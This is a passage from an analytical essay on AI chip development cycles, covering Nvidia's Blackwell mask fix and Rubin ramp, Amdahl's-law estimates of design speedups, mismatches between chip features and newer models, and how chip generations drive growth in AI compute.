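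Metal-only changes save fabrication time only if the foundry has set aside wafers with finished transistors. Suppose 40 of the 81 mask layers form the wiring. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, a stored wafer needs 40 to 60 days and a new one needs 81 to 122, so using the stored wafer saves about six to nine weeks. Without stored wafers, a metal-only change still saves the company money on masks and effort on verification, but the new wafers need all 81 layers.

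Published durations also allow a rough estimate of the delay from a major stepping. The wafers take 8 to 12 weeks from the new tape-out, and packaging and testing take another 4 to 8, so the corrected samples arrive three to five months later. Before that tape-out, the engineers have to find the cause of the fault, redesign the circuit and verify it again, so the total delay can easily reach half a year.

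### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

In August 2024, The Information reported that design flaws would delay Nvidia's Blackwell chips by three months or more. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a new version of TSMC's packaging method. Older versions use one large silicon interposer, which becomes fragile as packages grow. CoWoS-L uses an organic interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in it. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) explains that these materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package. The bridges between Blackwell's two compute dies must also be placed very precisely. The article also reports rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top few metal layers of the die, and the bumps that connect the die to its package.

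Nvidia confirmed fewer details, telling investors that it had changed a mask for the Blackwell GPU to improve yield (the share of manufactured chips that are usable), Fortune (2024) reported. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that no functional changes were necessary. He later admitted that the chip worked but that a design flaw had caused low yield, and he said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, according to TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*.

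TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* gives the most specific account of the repair, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. According to the article, Nvidia changed six mask layers and did not need a new tape-out, because the problem was in the wiring. Blackwell uses TSMC's 4-nanometre process, a refinement of the 5-nanometre one, so six layers would be about 7% of the mask set if the two processes use similar numbers of masks. This account fits the rumours about the top metal layers, although both rest on unnamed sources.

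Even this small repair took months to reach customers. According to the same report, Nvidia had resolved the instability in the metal layers by July and expected the updated chip in late October. Six layers take only a week or two to process, but the wafers also needed the unchanged layers around them, followed by packaging and testing.

Estimates of the delay depend on the milestone:

- Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported that racks with 72 GPUs would ship in early December 2024 instead of early November, and racks with 36 GPUs in early December instead of late September. That makes a delay of one to two months for the first racks.
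- Nvidia had planned to increase production in the third quarter of its financial year, and moved this to the fourth, according to Quartz. That is a delay of about one quarter for the ramp.
- Huang said in February 2025 that the problem had "probably cost us a couple of months", as Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Admits First Nvidia Blackwell Chips Faced Hiccups* reports.

A fair estimate of the delay is two to three months for volume shipments and somewhat less for the first racks. Patel and colleagues had predicted that volumes would be affected more than first deliveries. They also noted that TSMC lacked capacity for the new packaging method, so the fault did not cause the whole shortfall. Nvidia made up part of it by selling more of its older Hopper chips, so customers lost less computing power overall than the missing Blackwells would suggest.

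Nvidia and TSMC lost two to three months to a fault that affected only a few layers and left the circuits' functions unchanged, even though both companies gave it their full attention. A functional error in the base layers of a smaller company's chip would probably cause a much longer delay.

### Racks and the ramp to volume

Packaged Blackwell chips go from TSMC to companies that mount them on boards, and then to server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta that assemble the racks. Blackwell made this stage unusually hard. The Stack reports that Huang told investors that moving from systems of 8 linked GPUs to systems of 72 had changed the chassis, the hardware and the power delivery at once. Each rack draws about 125 kilowatts, whereas most data centres provide 12 to 20 per rack. Suppliers had to deal with overheating and leaking coolant, though Patel and colleagues judged most of these problems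 minor compared with the packaging fault.

Rubin systems went into service faster than Blackwell because Rubin kept more of the existing rack design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the largest cloud companies put Rubin systems into service in about one month, twice as fast as Blackwell. No chip design tool would have saved this time.

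Rubin also has an unusually complete public timeline. On 22 August 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had taped out six new chips for the platform and that all of them were in TSMC's factory (Taipei Times, 2025). The reported plan was to begin trial production in October and have a final design by March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025), so Nvidia apparently expected to keep refining the design for about seven months after tape-out. Customers received samples in February, and on 1 June Nvidia announced that the platform was ramping into full production, with more than 350 factories in its supply chain. The first racks sold in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

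In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion. Using estimated rack prices, Tom's Hardware calculated that this would equal roughly 180,000 to 290,000 GPUs if Nvidia sold only complete racks. By mid-November, Rubin racks were running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, according to Nvidia (2026). The platform therefore took at least about 12 months from tape-out to first sales and at least about 14 to large-scale use. Nvidia called this the fastest ramp in its history. Nvidia may have taken some of that time by choice, since it releases a new platform roughly once a year and has little commercial reason to launch one much earlier.

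### The whole schedule and Amdahl's law

Judging by published durations, the period after tape-out is so long because a new chip normally goes through the factory at least twice, once for the first samples and again for volume production.

| Stage after tape-out | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and first wafers | 8–12 weeks | Wong and colleagues |
| Packaging and testing of samples | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
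| Bring-up, qualification, new steppings | Rarely published | |
| Wafers for volume production | 3–4 months | Wong and colleagues |
| Packaging and testing in volume | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
| Putting racks into service | 1–2 months | Tom's Hardware |

The stages with known durations add up to about 8 to 12 months. Bring-up, any new stepping and rack assembly take additional time. A company can save time by ordering volume wafers before it has finished testing the samples, but it may have to scrap the wafers if it finds a serious fault. Rubin's 12 to 14 months are therefore close to what one would expect from these stages.

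Amdahl's law shows how much faster design could shorten the whole project. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a task has a limited effect, because the other parts take as long as before. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In an illustrative 36-month project, design takes 24 months and the work after tape-out takes 12. Design is two-thirds of the total, so *p* is 2/3. If design becomes four times faster, *s* is 4 and the overall speed-up is 1 / (1/3 + 1/6), which equals 2. Design then takes 6 months instead of 24, and the whole project takes 18. Even if design took no time, the project would still take 12 months, so faster design alone cannot give a speed-up of more than 3.

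No company publishes the time both before and after tape-out for a current AI chip, so a more realistic split has to combine sources. Rubin's time from tape-out to large-scale use is 14 months. The time before tape-out could be 18 months, Marc Swinnen's estimate for an Apple chip, or 10 to 22 months, if we subtract Rubin's 14 months from the two to three years that Vahdat gives for Google.

| Basis | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Total now | Design four times faster | Instant design |
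|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative project | 24 | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Swinnen's design time plus Rubin | 18 | 14 | 32 | 18.5 | 14 |
| Vahdat's lower figure, less Rubin | 10 | 14 | 24 | 16.5 | 14 |
| Vahdat's upper figure, less Rubin | 22 | 14 | 36 | 19.5 | 14 |

These rows mix companies with different chips and habits, so they give only an approximate range. In all of them, making design four times faster brings the total to between 16 and 20 months, and speeding it up further gains little. Manufacturing time then matters more. Cutting three months from it shortens the illustrative project by 8% at the original design speed, but by 17% once design is four times faster.

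The calculation assumes that faster design does not change the rest of the schedule, but it could make it shorter or longer. Better tools could prevent faults that would otherwise require another manufacturing run. If a major stepping adds six months, and better verification lowers the chance of needing one from 80% to 30%, the project saves three months on average after tape-out. Hasty design could instead cause more faults and more steppings, although the illustrative project would need three extra major steppings to lose the 18 months saved.

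Software could also become the new constraint. Software teams currently write drivers and firmware during layout and while the foundry makes the first wafers. If layout took days, they would have little more than the 8 to 12 weeks the foundry needs to produce first silicon. Unless the teams also worked faster, the chips would arrive before their software was ready, and the months saved in design would be lost waiting for it.

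## Why a chip specified years ahead can fit later AI models poorly

A long schedule delays chips, and it also forces architects to choose a chip's features before anyone has built the models it will run. In 2019 Dean put the forecast they need at two to five years ahead, based on 18 to 24 months of development and at least three years of service. The worry that such predictions will fail depends on four claims:

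1. Architects fix a chip's main features early in the project.
2. The chip then has to stay useful for years.
3. In that time, models change in ways that alter the best choice of features.
4. A chip with the wrong features leaves much of its hardware idle.

There is good evidence that chip architects make design choices early and that AI models change. The amount of hardware wasted as a result is much harder to estimate, because programmers and model builders adapt to the chips they have.

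### What architects cannot change late

The number format determines the circuits inside each multiplier. A floating-point number's significant digits are held in its mantissa. A multiplier for *M*-bit mantissas needs about (*M* + 1)² adders, which according to Dean is 576 for standard 32-bit numbers, 121 for the older 16-bit format and 64 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for machine learning. By the same formula, a 4-bit format with a one-bit mantissa needs only 4. An architect who expects models to tolerate 4-bit arithmetic can fit far more multipliers into the same area, but those multipliers are of little use to a model that needs 16 bits. Nvidia has made a large bet of this kind with Rubin, listing 50 quadrillion operations per second for each GPU at 4 bits and only 4 quadrillion at 16 bits.

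A finished chip cannot gain hardware support for a new number format. In 2026 Nvidia adopted the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip based on technology it had licensed from the start-up Groq. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic but not 4-bit. Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, said in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that the company had made some last-minute changes to the design, but native 4-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's own chip-to-chip links had to wait for later versions.

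The size of the matrix units is just as permanent. A grid 128 cells wide needs two passes to process a matrix 160 columns wide, and it uses an average of only 63% of its width over the two passes.

Nvidia has changed memory speed much later in a project. In the third quarter of 2025, at about the time the Rubin platform taped out, it raised the speed it required of Rubin's HBM. The three memory makers had to modify their designs, which TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) gives as one reason mass production was delayed. Nvidia later gave up much of the increase. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx reports in *Für Vera Rubin* that the memory bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack fell from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second. The links between GPUs also slowed from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, apparently because signals were unreliable at the planned speed.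 For Rubin Ultra, the next version, Nvidia reportedly plans stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12 because memory has become so expensive (Wang, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026).

None of the reasons given for these cuts involves a change in AI models. The cuts to Rubin's bandwidth were also small, at 11% for memory and 17% for links, whereas leaving out a number format can halve a chip's arithmetic speed.

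### How far ahead the forecast has to reach

The horizon has grown since 2019. Nvidia had been working on Rubin for three years by the time it declared the chips in full production (Zuhair, *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*), and large-scale use came later. In the earlier hypothetical project, RTL coding begins 12 months before tape-out. Rubin had taped out by August 2025, so on that schedule Nvidia would have settled its specification by about August 2024. A month later, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers.

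After new chips arrive, it also takes time to train and release models on them. Microsoft had its first rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on such racks until more than a year later (Lockwood 2026, *GTC 2026 recap*).

Forecasting the last years of a chip's life matters less than forecasting the first. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70–80% in two years, or roughly by half each year. An H100's earnings fall by a similar amount between its first and second year. At that rate, a chip with a six-year life earns about three-quarters of its total in the first two years. An architect who starts three years before deployment therefore needs a good forecast for three to five years ahead, but errors about the eighth year matter much less. The wait before deployment harms the forecast more than a long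 service life does, because it pushes the most valuable years further into the future.

### Operations per byte: a worked example

Newer models have most affected the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

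For each token, a weight (one of the model's learned numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token it is processing at that moment, then:

operations per byte = 2 × tokens processed together / bytes per weight

The multipliers have to wait for memory when this figure is below the chip's ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth. Ironwood's ratio is 316 for 16-bit numbers, as given earlier, and 632 for 8-bit numbers.

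Suppose one Ironwood runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. Fetching all the weights takes 9.6 milliseconds. To read a 2,000-token prompt, the chip does 280 trillion operations, which take 61 milliseconds at peak speed, so arithmetic limits the speed. To generate one token for one user, it does only 140 billion operations, which take 0.03 milliseconds, but it still has to fetch all the weights, so the multipliers are idle 99.7% of the time.

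Operators reduce the loss by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once. With 100 users, the chip does 3 milliseconds of arithmetic for every 9.6 milliseconds of fetching, so it runs at 32% of its peak speed. It needs 316 users to reach that speed.

Nvidia's chips have a similar imbalance. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives 8-bit ratios of 591 for the H100 and 584 for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Rubin's ratio depends heavily on the number format. The table uses Nvidia's peak inference figures, the reduced bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, and the assumption that the weights have the same format as the arithmetic.

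| Chip and format | Chip's operations per byte | Users needed for full speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 316 | 316 |
| Ironwood, 8-bit | 632 | 316 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,604 | 651 |

Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the data Rubin must fetch by three quarters, but it raises the chip's peak arithmetic speed by a factor of 12.5. Decode becomes faster, but a larger share of the multipliers sits idle.

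### How models changed the best balance

The example assumes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. For the same amount of arithmetic, DeepSeek's model has about 16 times as many weights to store as Meta's.

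This design also removes much of the benefit of batching. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 with 4-bit weights must serve 148 users at once to keep its multipliers busy with a dense model, and about 4,700 with DeepSeek's model.

The tokens in a prompt are also divided among the experts. A 2,000-token prompt gives each expert about 63 tokens, or 125 operations per byte at 8 bits, which is a fifth of Ironwood's ratio. Prefill kept the multipliers busy in the dense model, but with experts it is limited by memory bandwidth unless the prompt is longer than about 10,000 tokens or the operator combines several prompts. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for inference, reports the same trend in real workloads. Even so, decode in Alibaba's Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

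Long contexts require more memory capacity and bandwidth. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, which it reads again each time it generates a token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 gigabytes, about a quarter of an Ironwood's HBM. Batching does not reduce the amount stored or read per user, because each user has a separate cache.

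Reasoning models lengthen the decode phase, and agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps) often need both long contexts and fast output. Buck described future agents working with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context at about 1,000 tokens per second, a speed that makes sense only when no human is reading along. The code and searches that agents request run on the ordinary processors beside the GPUs, so those processors also have more work to do.

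Newer models also depend more on the links between chips. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that inference usually ran on a single chip before large language models. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips and has to send every token to the right ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate the fastest possible output for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert on each device and 32 tokens at a time. Each data exchange moves about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second. With two exchanges in each of 61 layers, a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a user receives at most 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links inside a Blackwell rack, the limit rises to about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical, but they show that an architect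 who expected dense models could have made the links far too slow.

Some of these changes were foreseeable. Dean's 2019 paper described large models that would activate only a small part of themselves for each input, much as mixture-of-experts models do. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) listed matrix multiplication, lower precision, and sparsity (skipping weights that are zero) as safe targets for chip designers. Designers who chose matrix multiplication and lower precision did well. Nvidia also built circuits that double the peak speed when two of every four weights are zero, but Yuan and Long note that deployed language models do not use them. The wrong forecast left that feature idle, but the rest of the chip remained useful.

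### How much of the chip goes to waste

DeepSeek's R1 model, running on a server with eight H100s, used about 0.6% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, according to Yuan and Long. DeepSeek's own service reaches 20–25% on similar hardware by spreading the model's experts over 144 GPUs and collecting requests from thousands of users. Yuan and Long are arguing for a cheap rival chip, made by Skymizer, for organisations with fewer users. Large AI companies buy most leading chips and have enough users to run them this way, so the higher figure is a better guide to how those chips perform in practice.

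The share of money wasted during decode is smaller than the share of multipliers sitting idle, because the memory is working at full speed and HBM is one of the most expensive parts of the package. The multipliers add to the cost of the silicon, but the owner can use them for prefill and training.

Much of the imbalance between arithmetic and memory would exist even if architects could predict models perfectly, because arithmetic is easier to add. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. They also found that HBM capacity and bandwidth each became about 35% more expensive per unit between 2023 and 2025. A company that could design a chip in a month would still face those prices, so a faster design cycle would remove only the part of the mismatch that comes from wrong forecasts.

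### Programmable and specialised chips

Software can recover some of the loss on installed chips. Engineers write new kernels (small programs that each run one operation on the chip) and adjust how work is divided among processors. Buck said that Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek's models and similar ones run four times as fast on the same GPUs between October 2025 and January 2026. If so, the earlier software had left unused three-quarters of the speed those GPUs could reach on these models.

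The search for better kernels used 1.2 million GPU-hours. At the 2026 H100 rate of $2.35 an hour, that is about $2.8 million, plus the time of some 400 engineers. A new leading-edge chip costs a few hundred million dollars to design and arrives years later. Programming is therefore the quicker response to a new model, although Nvidia has an interest in promoting its software and gains of this size may not be repeatable.

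Chips specified years ahead can still run most new models because those models are made of operations the chips already do well. A programmable accelerator can run a mixture-of-experts model that its architects never considered, since the experts are matrix multiplications too. If a chip supports 8-bit but not 4-bit arithmetic, software can still store weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits before multiplying. This saves memory bandwidth but doesn't provide the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

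Programmability helps less when a model needs unusual operations. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an experimental design for image recognition. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which were too narrowly optimised for matrix multiplication.

Greater specialisation raises both the possible gain and the risk. Groq and Cerebras built chips that kept all their data in fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson consider this a plausible choice when the companies started, about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the memory, and both companies had to add external memory. Yuan and Long estimate that storing DeepSeek-R1 with 4-bit weights would take about 1,700 of Groq's original chips. The most specialised chips would have a single model fixed in their wiring, and would have to repay their cost before that model became obsolete.

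Groq's design later became valuable again. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to its technology and for its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Nvidia now combines racks of 256 Groq chips with racks of 72 Rubin GPUs. The Groq chips process the expert layers because their memory is about seven times faster than HBM, while the GPUs hold the KV caches. Buck said that two Groq racks and one Rubin rack can do work that would take dozens of Groq racks on their own. A chip poorly suited to running whole models can still be the best choice for part of one, so an operator who owns several kinds of chip depends less on any single forecast.

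### The hardware lottery

Model builders also adapt their models to the available chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Zhao and colleagues describe how the company designed the model around this hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and compressed its KV cache to 70 kilobytes per token, about a seventh of Llama's. For a 100,000-token conversation, V3's cache takes up 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama's.

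Researchers adapt their models to the chips they have, which makes the mismatch look smaller than it is. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had worked out most of the methods behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix multiplications, and the approach wasn't widely accepted until about three decades later. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores for an image-recognition experiment. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

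If researchers drop ideas that run badly on current chips, the models that remain will fit those chips well. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence that the chip architects forecast well. The loss is in the models that nobody built or developed further, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

A more recent example shows how uncertain such judgements are. Text diffusion generates a whole passage at once and then refines it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, warns that chips optimised for Transformers, the usual design for language models, could hold this method back. But Ma and Patterson say that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which current chips have plenty of. If text diffusion fails to catch on, the chips' balance between arithmetic and memory is unlikely to be the reason, though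 a lack of mature software could be.

Adapting a model to hardware need not make it worse. A smaller KV cache, for example, would save money on almost any chip. The loss is greatest when a promising idea needs something that no current chip does well. Its supporters have to wait several years for suitable hardware, and chip companies have little reason to build that hardware until someone has shown that the idea works. Buck called the relation between hardware and models "chicken-and-egg" and described a mild version of this problem. Nvidia has a prototype that closely links 576 GPUs, but current models cannot take advantage of it.

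### Why Nvidia shelved Rubin CPX

Rubin CPX appears to have lost its purpose because workloads changed. Nvidia announced it in September 2025 as a GPU for prefill. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, welcomed its emphasis on arithmetic over memory bandwidth. It had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. GDDR7 has less bandwidth but draws less power. Six months after the announcement, Nvidia's roadmap no longer included the chip.

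Buck gave a different explanation, saying that Nvidia had pulled CPX to focus on bringing the Groq chips to market in 2026 and could handle only so many chips at once. He still thought CPX was a good idea, but said existing GPUs were good enough for prefill and operators could speed it up by adding more. Decode is harder to speed up that way, and faster decode shortens the wait for every token after the first. Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not cancelled CPX and expected to return to the idea with Feynman, a later generation.

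Changing workloads were therefore at most an indirect reason. Demand for fast agents made decode more urgent, and the Groq licence gave Nvidia a chip it could sell quickly, but prefill had not become less important. In September 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimated that prefill, which reads prompts and builds KV caches, made up more than half of inference work, as 李 reports in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*.

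Companies also change their roadmaps for reasons unrelated to models. In 2026, Nvidia reportedly dropped a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) reports a suspicion that the large package warped during manufacture.

Kuo also reported that Nvidia had revived CPX with 168 gigabytes of HBM and nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin GPU, and that production should begin in the first quarter of 2027. This redesign is better evidence of changed needs than the decision to shelve the chip. Longer contexts and mixture-of-experts models both make prefill depend more on memory, which would explain the move to HBM. Nvidia probably didn't switch to save money, since HBM costs more than GDDR7 and the company was reportedly cutting back on it in Rubin Ultra. If Kuo is right, Nvidia's original choice of memory was out of date within a year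 of the announcement, and customers will get the revised chip about a year and a half after that announcement.

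## How new chip generations contribute to the growth of AI compute

A chip with the wrong memory is less useful than it could have been, but its buyers still gain computing power. The design cycle may also slow the growth of total AI compute, depending on how much of that growth comes from better chips rather than from buying more chips.

### Better chips and higher spending

The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent on chips multiplied by their performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by about 1.49. Spending must therefore grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 / 1.49).

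Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the growth can be divided between the two factors. The logarithm of 1.49 is 44% of the logarithm of 2.5, so better chips account for about 44% of the growth and higher spending for the rest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 1.36 to 1.66 times, which puts the chips' share between 34% and 55%.

These rates cover different periods. The 2.5 describes sales since 2024, while the 1.49 describes chips bought from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The choice of period matters a great deal, because the balance changed from one year to the next. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Combining them with its yearly figures for performance per dollar gives the following:

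| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute sold | Share due to better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 15% |
| 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 57% |

Companies got more compute in 2024 almost entirely by spending more, but in 2025 more than half of the growth came from better chips. Another Epoch AI estimate, which counts compute in H100 equivalents, is that new capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025. That would lower the chips' share of that year's growth to about half.

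The calculation assumes that spending doesn't depend on the quality of the chips, which is unlikely. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May while usage climbed, and quotes an investor who thinks buyers are consuming more because prices are lower. If cheaper computing attracts extra spending, better chips contribute more to the growth of compute than the logarithmic calculation shows.

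### Why performance per dollar rises in spurts

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar for each quarter by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when most of the money still went to Hopper chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Blackwell systems made up a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024, almost half in the next quarter, and 79% by the end of 2025. Per GPU, the first Blackwell rack system, the GB200, offers about 1.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and its successor, the GB300, offers 2.3 times.

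A fitted growth rate therefore depends on how many spurts fall within the period. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the 2016 P100, which over nine years is also 49% a year.

A shift toward newer chips can cause a smaller jump in computing power within a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster.

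Epoch AI's measure has several limits:

- It uses peak speeds, and it counts chips when companies sell them, which can be months before anyone switches them on.
- It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as wide therefore earns no credit for the change.
- It uses a single price for most chips over their whole sales run, so it misses later discounts.
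- It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, far above the GB300.

Performance per dollar depends on pricing as well as engineering. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. If the margin fell to 50%, customers would get twice the performance per dollar from the same chips. According to Tom's Hardware, however, Nvidia plans to raise prices to recover higher component costs.

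### What else feeds training compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, faster than the chip market. Epoch AI broke down an earlier version of this trend, in which the training compute of the ten largest models at any time since 2018 grew about 4.2 times a year. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long, and had chips 1.41 times as fast. By the same logarithmic method, faster chips contributed only about 27% of the growth. Better use of the hardware may have added a little more, but Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models.

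Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because a developer who starts a run later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks an end to this trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

The leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the rest of the industry's. OpenAI's grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, regardless of progress in chip design.

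### What a shorter cycle would change

If each generation offers *g* times the performance per dollar of the one before, and generations arrive *T* years apart, then:

yearly growth = *g*^(1/*T*)

Development time does not appear in this formula. If a company that releases a chip every year cuts its development time from three years to two, customers get every design a year earlier. At current rates, this gives them 1.49 times as much performance per dollar at any given date. The advantage stays at 1.49 times because *g* and *T* don't change. Total compute sold grows by the same factor in a little over five months.

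Even this one-off gain is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the company could have built the same chip a year earlier, with the same manufacturing process and memory. If those weren't available yet, the company would have to keep the original release date. It could still finalize the design a year later, which would make the chip better suited to current AI models but wouldn't raise its peak speed.

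More frequent releases can raise the growth rate, but only if the gain per generation does not shrink in proportion:

| Release interval | Gain per generation | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.22× | 1.49× |
| 1 year | 1.49× | 1.49× |
| 1 year | 1.70× | 1.70× |
| 1 year | 2.22× | 2.22× |

A company that splits two years of improvement between two yearly chips is in the second row. Its customers still benefit slightly, because the newest chip on sale is on average six months old instead of twelve. Half a year of progress is a factor of about 1.22, and the gain again comes only once. To reach the lower rows, the company has to improve its chips more per year than before, for example with more engineers or AI tools that produce better designs.

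### Which gains follow the calendar

Suppliers control part of the improvement, since even the fastest designer has to wait for new manufacturing processes and new kinds of HBM.

Blackwell improved on Hopper without a new manufacturing process. Epoch AI notes that Hopper uses TSMC's 4N and Blackwell uses 4NP, two versions of the same process. Blackwell gained from packaging that joins two compute dies, although the second die adds to the cost. It also gained from more memory: a B300 (the Blackwell Ultra GPU) has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in an H200. Nvidia also linked 72 GPUs closely, up from 8.

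AI chip designers sometimes adopt a new manufacturing process years after it becomes available. TSMC expected its first revenue from 3-nanometre chips in early 2023. AMD's MI350 and Google's Ironwood used 3-nanometre technology in 2025, and Nvidia followed with Rubin in 2026. Nvidia may have waited for lower prices or better yields, but with a gap of more than three years, a faster designer could adopt a process sooner.

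The gains from new number formats depend on model developers as well as chip designers. Epoch AI found that, in the past, it took three to four years for most developers to adopt a new format. Releasing a 4-bit chip a year earlier is worth little if the models that would use it are not ready. These gains will also run out, because formats are already down to four bits and cannot keep halving in width.

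Designers have the most control over the architecture of the chip and the system around it, so faster design should help most there. But not every improvement there carries over to real work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic speed per unit of memory bandwidth has grown by about 30% a year on Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs, and that their launch prices rose by about 23% a year between 2007 and 2025. The gain in speed from one generation to the next can therefore be much larger than the gain in useful work per dollar, which is what matters to a buyer.

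### Capacity for AI agents

Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated how much the world's capacity to run AI agents grew between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. His index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once, based on its memory and chip-to-chip links as well as its arithmetic. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new tokens, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

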